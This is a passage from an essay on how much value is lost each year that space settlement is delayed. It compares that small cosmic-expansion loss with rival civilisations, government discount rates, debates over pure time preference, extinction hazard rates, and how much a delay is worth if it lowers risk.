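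Even then, Bennett and colleagues think a civilisation could enclose some of the background radiation in a container and use it as a new cold store. They conclude that a civilisation has no reason to start waiting until it controls all the matter it can reach and has used it up. This seems a strong reply to the case for leaving stars and gas unused today, though waiting at the very end could still bring a large bonus. Both arguments rely on the simplification that the background radiation is an unlimited heat sink. Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that it is actually finite, which could undermine both arguments.

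For the expansion loss rate, it doesn't matter much who is right, because both sides favour gathering resources early. In the original proposal, civilisations expand first and sleep afterwards. Bennett and colleagues say the cooling of the sky is another reason to take control of as much matter as possible.

### If somebody else gets there first

D is based on the assumption that the galaxies are empty and will stay empty until we arrive. Bostrom noted that the larger the region we consider, the less sure we can be that nobody else will settle parts of it first. If others are already expanding, our territory may end where it meets theirs, far short of the edge of the affectable universe.

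*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) models "grabby" civilisations, which expand at a steady speed, visibly change the regions they control and keep new civilisations like ours from arising there. If advanced life must pass through several very unlikely steps, we would expect most of it to appear much later than we did, on planets around long-lived stars. Grabby civilisations would explain our early arrival, because they would soon fill the universe and leave no room for latecomers.

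They estimate from this model that such civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume, and that we could meet one in about 200 million to 2 billion years. Each would end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Even the upper figure is about a thousandth of the affectable universe.

A simple calculation shows what this would do to the cost of delay. Suppose rivals are closing in from all sides at the same speed as we can travel, and that we would meet them T years from now if we left today. Each year we wait, they advance by one year's travel, and we later split the remaining gap with them. Our final radius therefore shrinks by half a year's travel. Ignoring the expansion of space, a delay of s years leaves us with a fraction

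(1 − s/2T)³

of the volume we could have had. The loss in the first year is 3/(2T), whatever the speed. For a meeting in 2 billion years this is 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, about four times D, and for a meeting in 200 million years it is about 40 times D. These figures are probably too high, since Hanson and colleagues' estimate is for the first meeting and rivals in other directions would be further off.

The loss would also no longer resemble a constant discount rate. If T were a billion years, waiting a billion years would reduce the territory by 87.5%, compared with 17% from expansion alone. After 2 billion years the rivals would reach Earth and nothing would be left to claim.

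Olson (2016), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, calculates how we and a single rival civilisation would divide an expanding universe. He assumes that both civilisations travel at the same speed, that whoever reaches a galaxy first keeps it, and that they neither share nor fight. Suppose we saw a rival start to expand 3 billion light years away, just as we set out. The rival would already have been expanding for the billions of years its light took to reach us. By Olson's formula, we would get about 35% of the volume we could have had without the rival if both sides travelled at half the speed of light, and 6% if they travelled at 90% of light speed.

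A further year's delay would then reduce our remaining share by a fraction of about 4.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ at half light speed, or 3.1 × 10⁻⁹ at 90%. These are roughly 2.5 and 17 times D. Faster travel increases the loss because it leaves the rival closer to us by the time we see it. Two such rivals, 90 degrees apart in the sky, would block us in every direction if the speed were above about 76% of light speed.

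Nobody has seen an expanding civilisation, but that is weak evidence against fast ones. If they travel at a large fraction of the speed of light, they arrive soon after their light does, which leaves little time to see them coming. Hanson and colleagues' numbers rest on a disputed theory about unlikely steps in evolution. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) avoids that theory by using a simpler model, in which any galaxy has a small, constant chance of launching self-spreading probes.

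In Kipping's model, with launches possible from 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, half the universe would be full by now if one galaxy in a million had launched probes at a tenth of light speed. For probes close to light speed, one in a billion would be enough, or about five launches in a region the size of the affectable universe. If launches were ten times rarer, only about 7% of the universe would be full, and if they were ten times more common, 99.9% would be. Nobody knows the real frequency even to within a factor of ten, so D might be almost exactly right or far too low.

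Whether losing galaxies to rivals is a loss depends on whose use of them counts. Let q be the value of a rival's use of a galaxy relative to ours. For galaxies that a rival would take if we didn't, the net loss is only 1 − q times the loss of our own territory. If our territory were shrinking by 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ a year and rivals would do 90% as much good with the galaxies, the net loss would be 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ a year, slightly below D. At q = 1, delay would cause no net loss, and if rivals would make better use of the galaxies than we would, delay would be an improvement.

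There are reasons to expect q to vary widely. Sandberg and colleagues suggest that a civilisation unsure of its own values might consider that aliens' goals could be valid too. But Olson points out that the expansion might be driven by a carelessly designed artificial superintelligence interested in little except resources. If its use of a galaxy were worth nothing, q would be zero and the full loss would count. If it filled its galaxies with suffering, q would be negative and the loss would be even greater.

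## How does it compare with the discount rates used in policy?

Governments discount future benefits at between 1% and 7% a year, which is tens or hundreds of millions of times the expansion loss rate D. Most of that gap comes from parts of the official rates that have little to do with D, such as an allowance for people getting richer. The exception is pure time preference which, like D, implies that the whole future loses value if it happens later. Economists and philosophers have argued about pure time preference for more than a century.

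### Britain's Green Book

British government departments appraise spending using the Treasury's manual, the Green Book. Until October 2026, its discount rate was 3.5% for the first 30 years of a project: 2% for growth, 1% for catastrophic risk and 0.5% for pure time preference. The rate fell to 3% for years 31 to 75 and 2.5% for years 76 to 125, because the inputs are uncertain that far ahead. Under this schedule, £100 of benefit in year 125 was worth £2.74 today, about twice as much as at a constant 3.5%.

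The Treasury set a separate rate of 1.5% for health. It left out the growth term because an extra year of life does not lose value as people grow richer, and the result was close to a discount rate on welfare itself. For projects lasting more than 50 years, officials also had to redo the calculation without pure time preference. The rates for this second calculation started at 3% and ended, after year 300, at 0.86%, which is still about 47 million times D.

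In their June 2026 review, Freeman and Groom recommended cutting the main rate to 3%. They kept pure time preference at 0.5% and raised η, the elasticity of marginal utility, from 1 to 1.25. They lowered growth from 2%, the average for 1949 to 1999, to 1.5%, which is closer to the record of the last 50 years and to official forecasts. They also subtracted 0.5% for rare disasters:

0.5% + 1.25 × 1.5% − 0.5% = 1.875%

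Freeman and Groom then settled on 2%, partly because inflation-linked government bonds pay about that much. Adding 1% for risk gives 3%.

This 1% is the same size as the old allowance for catastrophe but has a different justification. According to Freeman and Groom, the old allowance combined existential risk, individual mortality and the chance of a project becoming obsolete, in unspecified proportions. The new one is justified because ordinary projects tend to pay off most when society is already doing well, which is when extra money does less good. Projects that pay off in a crisis, such as preparations for a pandemic, would get a rate of only 1.5%.

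A disaster that people survive should lower the discount rate, because it leaves them poorer and makes a benefit that reaches them worth more. The chance that nobody survives raises the rate, because the benefit would then be worth nothing. This difference explains the subtraction for rare disasters, even though an older rule added 1% for catastrophe.

For later years, Freeman and Groom proposed 2.5% up to year 75 and 2.25% up to year 125, which makes £100 in year 125 worth £4.46 today. Beyond that, they proposed that officials analyse the effects on welfare directly instead of using a standard rate, because small changes in the rate make enormous differences to the result. The review also proposed dropping the second calculation without pure time preference, and having officials publish the undiscounted benefits for each period so that people can debate fairness between generations separately.

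The Treasury has acted on much of this. It announced the cut to 3% on 4 September 2026, saying it wanted to give transport, housing and social infrastructure a "fairer hearing" (Reuters, *Britain eases infrastructure approval rules to boost investment*, 2026). The Budget confirmed the change. The University of York (2026), where Freeman works, reports that ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, and that the government will review the rate every five years.

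### Circular A-4 in the United States

In the 2003 version of Circular A-4, the US Office of Management and Budget told agencies to calculate the costs and benefits of regulations at discount rates of both 3% and 7%. The higher rate approximates the average pre-tax return on private investment, which society gives up if a regulation displaces such investment. The lower rate approximates the return savers earned on government bonds after inflation. Since both rates come from markets, neither includes a separate figure for pure time preference. Britain also used a rate based on private returns until 2003, when HM Treasury switched to one calculated from time preference and economic growth.

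In November 2023 the Biden administration replaced the two rates with a single one tied to a moving average of the yields on ten-year government bonds. According to the White House's *Valuing the Future* (2024), this came to 2%. On 31 January 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14192, which directed the Office of Management and Budget to revoke the 2023 circular and reinstate the 2003 one. A benefit of $100 in 50 years is worth about $37 today at 2%, but $23 at 3% and $3.40 at 7%. The 2003 circular still lets agencies add a calculation at a lower positive rate when a regulation has important effects on future generations.

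### Stern, Nordhaus and the experts

The best-known dispute over discount rates concerned climate change. The economist Nicholas Stern led a review for the British government, published in 2006, that called for deep cuts in emissions straight away. William Nordhaus, who had built one of the first models to combine the economy with the climate, favoured modest cuts that would grow over time. Much of their disagreement came from three numbers:

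| | Pure time preference (δ) | η | Growth (g) | Discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% |

Damage of £1 billion in 100 years counts as about £249 million today at Stern's rate and £4.7 million at Nordhaus's. The growth term accounts for 2.7 of the 4.1 percentage points between the two rates and pure time preference for the other 1.4, although people often remember the dispute as one over impatience.

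Stern's 0.1% is in substance a hazard rate. He rejected pure time preference, or impatience, and included the 0.1% to allow for the chance that humanity would become extinct. It implies a chance of almost 10% that humanity dies out within a century. HM Treasury later cited his ethical rejection of pure time preference as the reason for its extra calculation without it.

Nordhaus replied that Stern's values did not fit the returns people demand on their savings and led to strange conclusions. He imagined a "wrinkle" in the climate that would permanently reduce world consumption by 0.1% a year from 2200. When η is 1, losing 0.1% of consumption does the same harm however rich people are, so only the 0.1% discount on welfare makes later losses count for less. Together, these losses are about 820 times as bad as losing 0.1% this year. On Stern's assumptions, it would therefore be worth giving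 up as much as 56% of one year's world consumption now to prevent the wrinkle. With δ at 1.5% and η still at 1, the figure falls to about 0.4%.

The best available survey of expert opinion is *Discounting Disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman, Groom and Nesje, 2018), which drew on more than 200 economists who had published on discounting. Their median value for pure time preference was 0.5%, and their mean was 1.1%. The most common answer was zero, and a few very high answers, up to 8%, pulled the mean up. The survey was about public projects with effects across generations, so it is weak evidence of what these economists would say about a delay of a million years.

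Opinion does not appear to be moving towards higher values. *Social Discount Rates for Cost Benefit Analysis* (Freeman, Groom and Spackman, 2018), an earlier report for the Treasury, gave a plausible range of 0% to 1%. In 2026 Freeman and Groom listed two plausible values, 0% and 0.5%. They chose 0.5%, but warned that good estimates of what the public prefers are scarce.

### The rates side by side

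The table treats each rate as constant. The smallest discount factors appear as the nearest power of ten.

| Yearly rate | Ratio to D | Half-life | Factor after 100 years | Factor after 10,000 years | Factor after 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D (1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰) | 1 | 3.8 billion years | 0.99999998 | 0.999998 | 0.9998 |
| 0.1% (Stern's extinction allowance) | 5.5 million | 693 years | 0.905 | 0.00005 | 10⁻⁴³⁴ |
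| 1% | 55 million | 70 years | 0.37 | 10⁻⁴³ | 10⁻⁴³²¹ |
| 3.5% (Green Book until October 2026) | 193 million | 20 years | 0.032 | 10⁻¹⁴⁹ | 10⁻¹⁴⁹⁴⁰ |
| 7% (Circular A-4, upper rate) | 385 million | 10 years | 0.0012 | 10⁻²⁹⁴ | 10⁻²⁹³⁸⁴ |

Over a century, Stern's 0.1% and D give fairly similar results, since both leave at least 90% of the value. After a million years, D has removed 0.02% of the value, and the other rates have removed effectively all of it. At 0.1%, a benefit a million years away would count for less than one unit today even if each of the about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe yielded 10³⁰⁰ units.

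The last two columns show what happens if someone applies a rate designed for projects such as railways to the settlement of space. They are not a criticism of the Green Book, because the Treasury never meant anyone to use 3.5% over such long periods, and its calculations have stopped at 125 years since 2018.

### Where the gap comes from

The old British rate is the easiest to take apart, because the Treasury published its components.

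Growth made up 2 points of the 3.5%. The growth term reflects how much an extra pound will help people richer than we are, whereas D is about how many galaxies a civilisation can still reach. An extra galaxy might matter less to a civilisation that already has billions, but the elasticity of value allows for that with an adjustment that depends on the number of galaxies rather than the date.

Growth also can't continue at today's pace for cosmic lengths of time. At 2% a year for 10,000 years, each person would consume about 10⁸⁶ times as much as now, or roughly a million times today's consumption for every atom in the observable universe. Once growth stops, the growth term is zero. If consumption per person levelled off at a million times today's and η were 1, an extra unit of consumption would do a millionth as much good as it does now, whether it arrived in year 10,000 or year 10 billion.

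The 1% for catastrophic risk partly reflected the chance that nobody will be around to benefit. If it were a yearly chance of extinction, humanity would have less than one chance in 20,000 of lasting another thousand years, which is clearly not what the Treasury believed. People can reduce the risk of extinction, but nobody knows how to slow cosmic expansion.

That leaves 0.5% for pure time preference, which is still about 27 million times D. At that rate, delaying the whole future by a year reduces its value by about 0.5%, and the lost galaxies add almost nothing to that. Even a δ a thousand times smaller than the Treasury's would be more than 27,000 times D. So the loss of galaxies matters only to people whose pure time preference is zero or extremely close to it.

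### The case against pure time preference

In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), the philosopher Henry Sidgwick argued that, from an impartial point of view, how much someone's happiness matters can't depend on when they live. A toothache in 2300 hurts as much as one today. If impartiality rules out counting people for less because of where they live, it seems to rule out doing so because of when they live.

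Ramsey agreed, and in the 1928 paper behind the Ramsey rule he called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination. But he also worked out what would happen with a positive rate, which is the version economists now use. He had been less stern about discounting in 1925, when he told a Cambridge society that the eventual cooling and death of the world didn't trouble him because, at compound discount, its present value was almost nothing.

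In *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992), the economist Tyler Cowen and the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that each of the reasons people give for discounting supports something other than a discount for time itself. For example, later benefits may be less certain, but then we should multiply them by their probability. A fixed yearly percentage is a poor substitute, because some predictions about next year are less reliable than predictions about the next century. If later people will be richer, we can count their wealth directly, which will also give the right answer for those who turn out to be poor.

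Parfit showed that at a discount rate of 5% a year, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 500 years. No one defends this result on its own merits, but it follows from applying an ordinary interest rate to lives.

### The case for it

Nordhaus based his argument on how people behave. They borrow at interest to have things sooner, and they demand a return before they will save. He argued that a democratic government that ignores these preferences overrides its own citizens.

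But much of this behaviour reflects expected growth and risk, and some reflects mortality, because a saver might die before enjoying the money. Society outlives any one saver, and Freeman and Groom recommend leaving individual mortality out of the social rate. Impatience for one's own pleasures also differs from indifference to other people's, and Ord cites evidence that people care little about timing when the benefits go to others. Future people, who would also be affected, can't vote or take part in today's markets.

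Another argument is that a zero rate demands too much sacrifice. The economist Partha Dasgupta made this point against Stern's values with a simple model in which all output comes from capital. Society earns a return r on whatever it saves, and under the Ramsey rule consumption should grow at (r − δ)/η. Growth in this model equals the share of output saved multiplied by r, so the best share to save is

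(r − δ)/(ηr)

With a return of 4% and Stern's values for δ and η, people today would have to save 97.5% of output and live on the other 2.5%. Raising η to 2 halves the saving rate to about 49%, so a high δ isn't the only way to avoid such a large sacrifice. Technological progress also reduces the need to save, because future people will be richer anyway. Cowen and Parfit add that if morality can't require such sacrifices, we should say so openly and limit the sacrifice. A discount rate also excuses harm to future people that we could avoid with very little sacrifice.

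A third argument is mathematical. If the future never ends, undiscounted totals are often infinite, and we can't rank two futures that both add up to infinity. In *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (1960), the economist Tjalling Koopmans proved that any complete ranking of endless futures must show some impatience if it meets certain conditions. These include that tiny changes in welfare never make the ranking jump, and that removing a shared beginning from two futures doesn't change which is better.

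Treating generations equally can lead to a contradiction when there are infinitely many of them. Suppose their welfare is 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on for ever. Now raise the first generation from 0 to 1. The new future is better for one generation and worse for none, so it ought to be better overall. Yet both futures contain infinitely many 0s and infinitely many 1s, so we could turn one into the other by rearranging the generations. If rearranging never matters, the two futures must be equally good.

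The economist Peter Diamond showed in 1965 that even a weaker form of equal treatment, which requires only that swapping two generations makes no difference to the ranking, is incompatible with two other conditions. The first is that a gain for one generation that leaves the rest no worse off is always an improvement. The second is that small changes in the generations' welfare don't make the ranking jump.

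We can accept these theorems and still choose which condition to give up. We could keep equal treatment and accept that some pairs of endless futures have no ranking. For instance, we could call one future better than another if its running total eventually moves ahead and stays ahead, which gives the right answer in the example above. Koopmans's result also doesn't support any particular rate, since a δ of 0.5% satisfies his conditions and so does one a trillion times smaller.

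The argument I find hardest to dismiss—

that we owe more to people near us in time—starts from ordinary partiality. Parents may put their own children first, and many people think a country may favour its own citizens. The economist Kenneth Arrow argued in 1999 that a generation may likewise give its own interests extra weight. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen has since defended a version of this, which he calls discounting for kinship.

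Partiality doesn't produce a constant yearly rate, however. We may feel closer to our grandchildren than to people in the year 3000, but hardly anyone feels closer to people in the year 1,003,000 than to people in the year 1,004,000. Cowen and Parfit also think that some duties, such as not causing serious harm, don't weaken with distance. If remote strangers count a tenth as much as our children, the weight falls to 0.1 within a few centuries and stays there. The discount rate is then zero over cosmic time, and D again matters for choices about when to set out.

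### Could D take its place?

Someone who rejects pure time preference might still want a small positive discount rate to keep the total value of an endless future finite. D looks like a natural candidate because it is positive and comes from physics.

D is a principled rate for deciding when to begin expanding, and it doesn't depend on impatience, but that doesn't justify using it to give less weight to people who live later. Uranium-238 has a half-life of about 4.5 billion years, so it decays at 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ a year, very close to D. That rate is objective too, but it gives us no reason to think that happiness loses value at the same speed.

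If we used D as a weight on welfare anyway, a constant stream of welfare lasting forever would be worth 5.5 billion times its first year. That total is finite but too large to solve the problem of excessive sacrifice. In Dasgupta's model, with η at 1, society should save 99.9999995% of its output. Nordhaus's wrinkle would be about 5.5 billion times as bad as losing 0.1% of consumption this year, and preventing it would justify giving up almost everything people consume in a year. The total would become infinite again if welfare kept doubling every three billion years.

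The physical loss also stops once only the Local Group is left. If the weight on welfare followed that loss, it would level off at about three billionths, and an endless constant stream of welfare would have an infinite total.

When D is applied to start dates, it multiplies the value of the whole future, so it can't make an infinite total finite. If that value is infinite, the 99.98% left after a million years' delay is infinite too, and the delay appears to cause no loss.

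The cosmology behind D offers a better reason to expect a finite total. In the standard model, a civilisation can reach only a finite amount of matter, and the temperature floor limits how much computation each joule can support. If every life needs at least some minimum of energy, the number of possible lives is finite, and we can add them up with equal weights. But if dark energy faded enough for expansion to stop accelerating for good, there might be no limit to the matter within reach, and the total could be infinite. D would then be zero, so discounting at that rate would not make the total finite.

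## What other yearly losses are larger?

Someone who rejects pure time preference can still have reason to give later benefits less weight. Humanity may die out before a benefit arrives, and the effects of what we do today may fade. Both possibilities reduce expected value by some share each year, and on most estimates that share is far larger than D.

### Hazard as a discount rate

The hazard rate, h, is the yearly probability of an event that ends the stream of future value. If h is constant, the chance of surviving t years is exp(−ht). A benefit v in year t arrives only if humanity survives until then, so its expected value is v × exp(−ht), the same as if it were discounted at a rate of h. At a hazard of 0.1% a year, an endless future is worth as much as 1,000 certain years.

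D lowers the value of the future only if departure is delayed, whereas h lowers the value of every later date even if the ships leave on time. A hazard that never went away would also make D less important, because the galaxies that pass out of range this year are those a craft leaving now would reach last. Light needs about 27 billion years to reach half of the reachable galaxies, and at a hazard of one in a billion a year, the chance of surviving that long is about 2 × 10⁻¹². The loss of galaxies is therefore large only in futures where the hazard becomes extremely low.

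### How large the hazard is

Nobody can measure the rate of human extinction directly, because humans have never gone extinct. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) instead estimated limits on the natural rate from the age of our species, which is at least 200,000 years. If the rate were one in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long would be about one in a million, so the natural rate is almost certainly lower. At one in 87,000 a year, the chance would be 10%, so the rate is probably below that too. Using the age of the genus *Homo*, about two million years, lowers the rate that gives a 10% chance of survival to one in 870,000 a year.

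That last figure is still 6,300 times D, but it is only an upper bound. Lowering the bound to D by this method would require a survival record of about 12.7 billion years.

Survivorship bias could distort these bounds, since a species that died out early would have nobody to calculate them. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled this by supposing that early humans had to pass some further step, such as inventing writing, before they could study their own past. If the extinction hazard were high, the few lineages that reached this step would mostly have done so quickly and would look back on a shorter history than ours. In the simplest version of the model, correcting for the bias changes the bounds by less than a factor of two. The correction becomes serious only if the step takes a nearly fixed time, close to 200,000 years, which they consider implausible.

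The bounds on natural extinction risk don't cover dangers that our ancestors never faced. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and one in two. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the extinction risk that year was at least one in 3,000, more than four times the loosest natural bound of one in 14,000.

In *The precipice*, Ord put existential risk over the next century at about one in six. Spread evenly, that is 0.18% a year, or ten million times D. His estimate covers any permanent loss of humanity's potential, which is easier to bring about than extinction. According to *Extinction of the human species*, to cause extinction a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually everyone, across a wide range of environments, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce.

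| Hazard | Yearly rate | Ratio to D |
|---|---|---|
| Collapse of the vacuum (upper bound) | 10⁻⁹ | 5.5 |
| Mass extinctions, 18 in 541 million years | 3.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 180 |
| Natural extinction, from the age of *Homo* (probable upper bound) | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 6,300 |
| Natural extinction, from the age of our species (near-certain upper bound) | 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 380,000 |
| Existential risk, Ord's 2020 estimate | 0.18% | 10 million |
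| Human extinction, Martin Rees's 2003 estimate of 50% in a century | 0.69% | 38 million |

The first row refers to a hypothetical change in the lowest energy state of space, which would destroy everything it reached. It is the only hazard here whose limit is close to D, and settling nearby stars would not protect against it.

### Growth against fading influence

An event can cancel the good someone does today without ending humanity. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Tarsney tests whether this possibility defeats longtermism, the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on effects in the far future. He compares two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would yield about 10,000 years of healthy life. Work on existential risk would slightly raise the chance that civilisation still exists in 1,000 years.

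Tarsney estimates that $1 million would raise the chance by only 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. He assumes that all of humanity's labour over the next thousand years could raise it by one percentage point, then calculates what share of that labour $1 million would buy.

After the first thousand years, settlers spread out from Earth at a tenth of the speed of light. The volume they occupy grows with the cube of time, and each star supports 300 million people on average. "Nullifying events", after which it no longer matters whether humanity survived the first thousand years, happen at a rate of r a year. A later catastrophe counts as one because it destroys the civilisation that the money helped to save. The appearance of another civilisation that would have filled the gap if humanity had died out also counts.

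The chance that no such event has happened by year t is exp(−rt), so r acts as a discount rate on the benefit. If stars were evenly spread, the benefit from settlement would be proportional to

∫ t³ exp(−rt) dt = 6/r⁴, from t = 0 to infinity

Dividing r by ten would then multiply the benefit by 10,000. Tarsney's full model also allows for the crowding of stars in the Milky Way. At an r of 0.1%, money spent on reducing existential risk does only 0.03% as much good as the health programmes. At 0.001%, it does 33,000 times as much. The two options are equal at an r of about 0.0135%, or one event in 7,400 years. If humanity never leaves the Solar System, the benefit grows only as 1/r, and r has to be below 0.0000012%, or one event in 83 million years, for spending on existential risk to do more good.

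These thresholds are about 740,000 and 66 times D. Ord's figure for current risk is more than 13 times the higher threshold, so on Tarsney's assumptions the health programmes would be the better choice if today's level of risk lasted for ever. But he deliberately chose assumptions unfavourable to longtermism. If $1 million raised the chance of survival by one in ten billion, and the Solar System came to hold 100 times as much value as Earth does today, the Earth-bound threshold would rise to 0.6% a year.

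Tarsney leaves cosmic expansion out of the model. Expansion matters only over billions of years, and if r is low enough for those years to count, work on existential risk is already far better than the alternative. At an r of one in 100,000 per year, 99% of the work's benefit arrives within about a million years, and delaying departure by that long would lose 0.018% of the reachable galaxies.

Tarsney also considers uncertainty about r. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that humanity ever settles space and, if it does, a one-in-a-thousand chance that r is one in a million or less. These chances alone make the work on existential risk worth 47 times as much as the health programmes. Tarsney is uneasy about this result because it depends on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs.

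### The washout argument

Schwitzgebel (2023) argues in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism* that nothing we can do now has more than a negligible expected benefit beyond a billion years from now. One of his arguments is that the risk of a good deed losing its influence compounds over time. If the risk is 50% each century, the chance that the deed still matters in a billion years is one in 2 to the power of ten million. Even if the risk were only 1% per million years, 0.004% of the expected effect would remain after a billion years. That rate is still 55 times D. At D, 83% would remain.

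Schwitzgebel also argues that we can't tell which actions would help. Suppose a nuclear war had a 5% chance of destroying humanity but taught the survivors to be careful, cutting the risk of extinction from 2% to 1.9% a century. The chance of surviving 10,000 years would rise from 13.3% to 14.0%. His point is that we can easily invent such stories and have no good way to choose between them. If he is right, the problem is worse than a high discount rate, because we wouldn't know whether the benefit we were discounting was positive.

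The compounding argument is strongest for reforms that later generations can undo. Extinction is much harder to undo, and Schwitzgebel accepts that obliterating the Earth would probably make the billion-year future much worse.

A delay in expansion could also wash out. If a decision today sets space travel back by a year, later engineers may catch up. With a 50% chance of catching up each century and a launch 1,000 years from now, the expected delay at launch is 1/1,024 of a year, and the expected loss of galaxies shrinks by the same factor. After the launch, however, no one can recover a galaxy that has passed out of range.

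### When the rate is uncertain

Nobody knows what the hazard will be in 10,000 years. A natural response is to average the plausible rates and discount at the result. The economist Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, argued that we should average the discount factors instead. He was writing about interest rates, but the mathematics is the same for hazards. If the rate is r₁ with probability p₁, r₂ with probability p₂ and so on, the expected discount factor for year t is

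A(t) = p₁ exp(−r₁t) + p₂ exp(−r₂t) + …

The effective rate at that date is the share by which A(t) shrinks each year. It is an average of the possible rates, each weighted by its term's share of A(t). The term with the lowest rate shrinks most slowly, so it eventually makes up almost the whole sum. The higher rates "discount themselves exponentially out of existence" (Weitzman 2009, *Risk-Adjusted Gamma Discounting*), and the effective rate falls towards the lowest possible one.

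For example, suppose there is a 50% chance that humanity faces a hazard of 1% a year for as long as it waits to leave Earth, and a 50% chance that it faces none, in which case waiting loses only D. The table shows the weight on a departure t years from now.

| Years until departure | Discount factor | Effective rate at that date | Constant rate that gives the same factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
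| 100 | 0.684 | 0.27% | 0.38% |
| 500 | 0.503 | 0.0067% | 0.14% |
| 1,000 | 0.50002 | 0.000045% | 0.069% |
| 10,000 | 0.499999 | 0.000000018% (D) | 0.0069% |

Averaging the rates would have given a constant 0.5% a year and a discount factor of 2 × 10⁻²² after 10,000 years. The correct factor is almost exactly one half, because by then the dangerous scenario contributes almost nothing and the safe one has lost only two millionths of its value.

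For hazards, the decline also reflects learning. Someone who started with equal odds and then saw humanity survive for 1,000 years should put the chance of the 1% hazard at one in 22,000.

The result depends on the uncertain rate being a lasting one. If the rate were instead redrawn every century, with equal odds of 1% or D, each century would multiply the factor by 0.684. After 100 centuries the factor would be 3 × 10⁻¹⁷, because a long future would almost certainly include many centuries at the 1% rate. Weitzman accepts that his result eventually fails if rates keep returning to an average, though it can hold for centuries if they return slowly.

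### An objection to averaging discount factors

The economist Christian Gollier pointed out that averaging can also give the opposite answer. Suppose 1% and D were possible rates of return on savings. We could ask how much £1 saved today would grow to by year 10,000, instead of what a payment in that year is worth today. The average is £1.3 × 10⁴³, nearly all of it from the 1% scenario. By this test, a project that costs £1 today has to pay at least that much in year 10,000, whereas by Weitzman's it only has to pay £2. As the wait gets longer, Gollier's effective rate rises towards the highest possible one.

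Gollier and Weitzman (2009) resolved the puzzle in *How Should the Distant Future Be Discounted when Discount Rates are Uncertain?* by accounting for how much an extra pound matters to people in each scenario. Both methods then give the same rate, which declines towards the lowest possible rate. Their proof assumes that people plan their saving optimally and that the true rate of return, once known, never changes.

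The puzzle arises for investors because savings can move a pound from one date to another, so they have to choose a date at which to compare costs and benefits. It doesn't arise for hazards, because a discount factor for hazard is a probability of survival. If there is a 50% chance that humanity is safe and a 50% chance that it is almost certainly doomed, its chance of surviving is about 50%.

### Whether D is the floor

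D is a kind of minimum discount rate for decisions about when to set out. Galaxies pass out of reach however safe humanity is, so every scenario loses D each year on top of any loss from hazards, and averaging the scenarios can't give a rate below D.

The floor assumes that value is proportional to the number of galaxies and that dark energy is constant. Weitzman's argument also applies to the cosmology. If there is a 1% chance that waiting loses no galaxies, and the future is worth the same today whether or not that is true, then after a delay of about 25 billion years that possibility accounts for half of the remaining expected value. After that, the effective rate is below half of D and keeps falling.

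The floor for benefits that don't depend on the departure date is the lowest hazard humanity might face. That could be zero, so D isn't a floor for these benefits either.

### Whether humanity could become that safe

Tarsney gives reasons to doubt that the hazard will fall very far. A century ago, people could hardly have imagined most of the existential risks that worry us now, and new technology may create others. Spreading to other planets is a good defence against asteroids but a much weaker one against engineered diseases or artificial superintelligence. Old dangers also persist, because people rarely forget how to make a weapon and weapons tend to get cheaper to make. If the hazard settled at one in 10,000 a year, humanity could expect to last about another 10,000 years, and hardly any of the reachable galaxies would matter.

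On the other hand, a civilisation that survived its most dangerous period might become very secure. Cheap detection and sterilisation could stop epidemics, and settlements around separate stars could outlast local disasters. Trustworthy AI systems might enforce treaties against weapons of mass destruction indefinitely.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the hazard falls to one in ten billion a year, and that otherwise it stays at one in 10,000. The expected lifetime of civilisation is then about five billion years, even though there is a 50% chance that it lasts only about 10,000 years. The safe scenario would add 10,000 years or less to the expected lifetime only if its probability were one in a million or less. Such confidence about the distant future of technology seems hard to justify.

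People can also change these odds, because most of today's hazard comes from human activity, whereas no known spending would slow cosmic expansion. Tarsney cites an estimate that $250 billion spent on biosecurity would cut the risk of extinction from misused biotechnology by at least 1%. Estimates of that risk over the next century run from 1.6 in a million to 2%. At the low end, the spending would save the same share of the future that expansion removes in about 90 years of delay, and at the high end, the share it removes in 1.1 million years.

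## How much delay is a reduction in risk worth?

Delaying space settlement and increasing existential risk each remove a share of the future's expected value. We can therefore calculate how much a delay must reduce that risk to be worthwhile.

### The break-even condition

Let p be the chance of a good long-term future if a civilisation sets out as soon as it can, and let V be the value of that future. Setting out at once has an expected value of pV. Now suppose the civilisation waits T years and uses the time to make itself safer, which raises the chance to p + Δp. The wait also shrinks what it can reach by a factor of exp(−DT), so the expected value becomes (p + Δp) × V × exp(−DT). This is larger than pV when

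ln(1 + Δp/p) > DT

V cancels, and for small gains the left side is approximately Δp/p, so a delay is worthwhile only if the chance of a good future rises by a larger percentage than the number of reachable galaxies falls. The table gives the break-even risk reduction for each delay, which is the smallest gain that makes up for the galaxies lost.

| Delay | Smallest relative gain (Δp/p) | Smallest Δp if p is 80% | Smallest Δp if p is 10% |
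|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 in 5.5 billion | 1 in 6.9 billion | 1 in 55 billion |
| 10 years | 1 in 550 million | 1 in 690 million | 1 in 5.5 billion |
| 100 years | 1 in 55 million | 1 in 69 million | 1 in 550 million |
| 10 million years | 1 in 550 | 1 in 690 | 1 in 5,500 |

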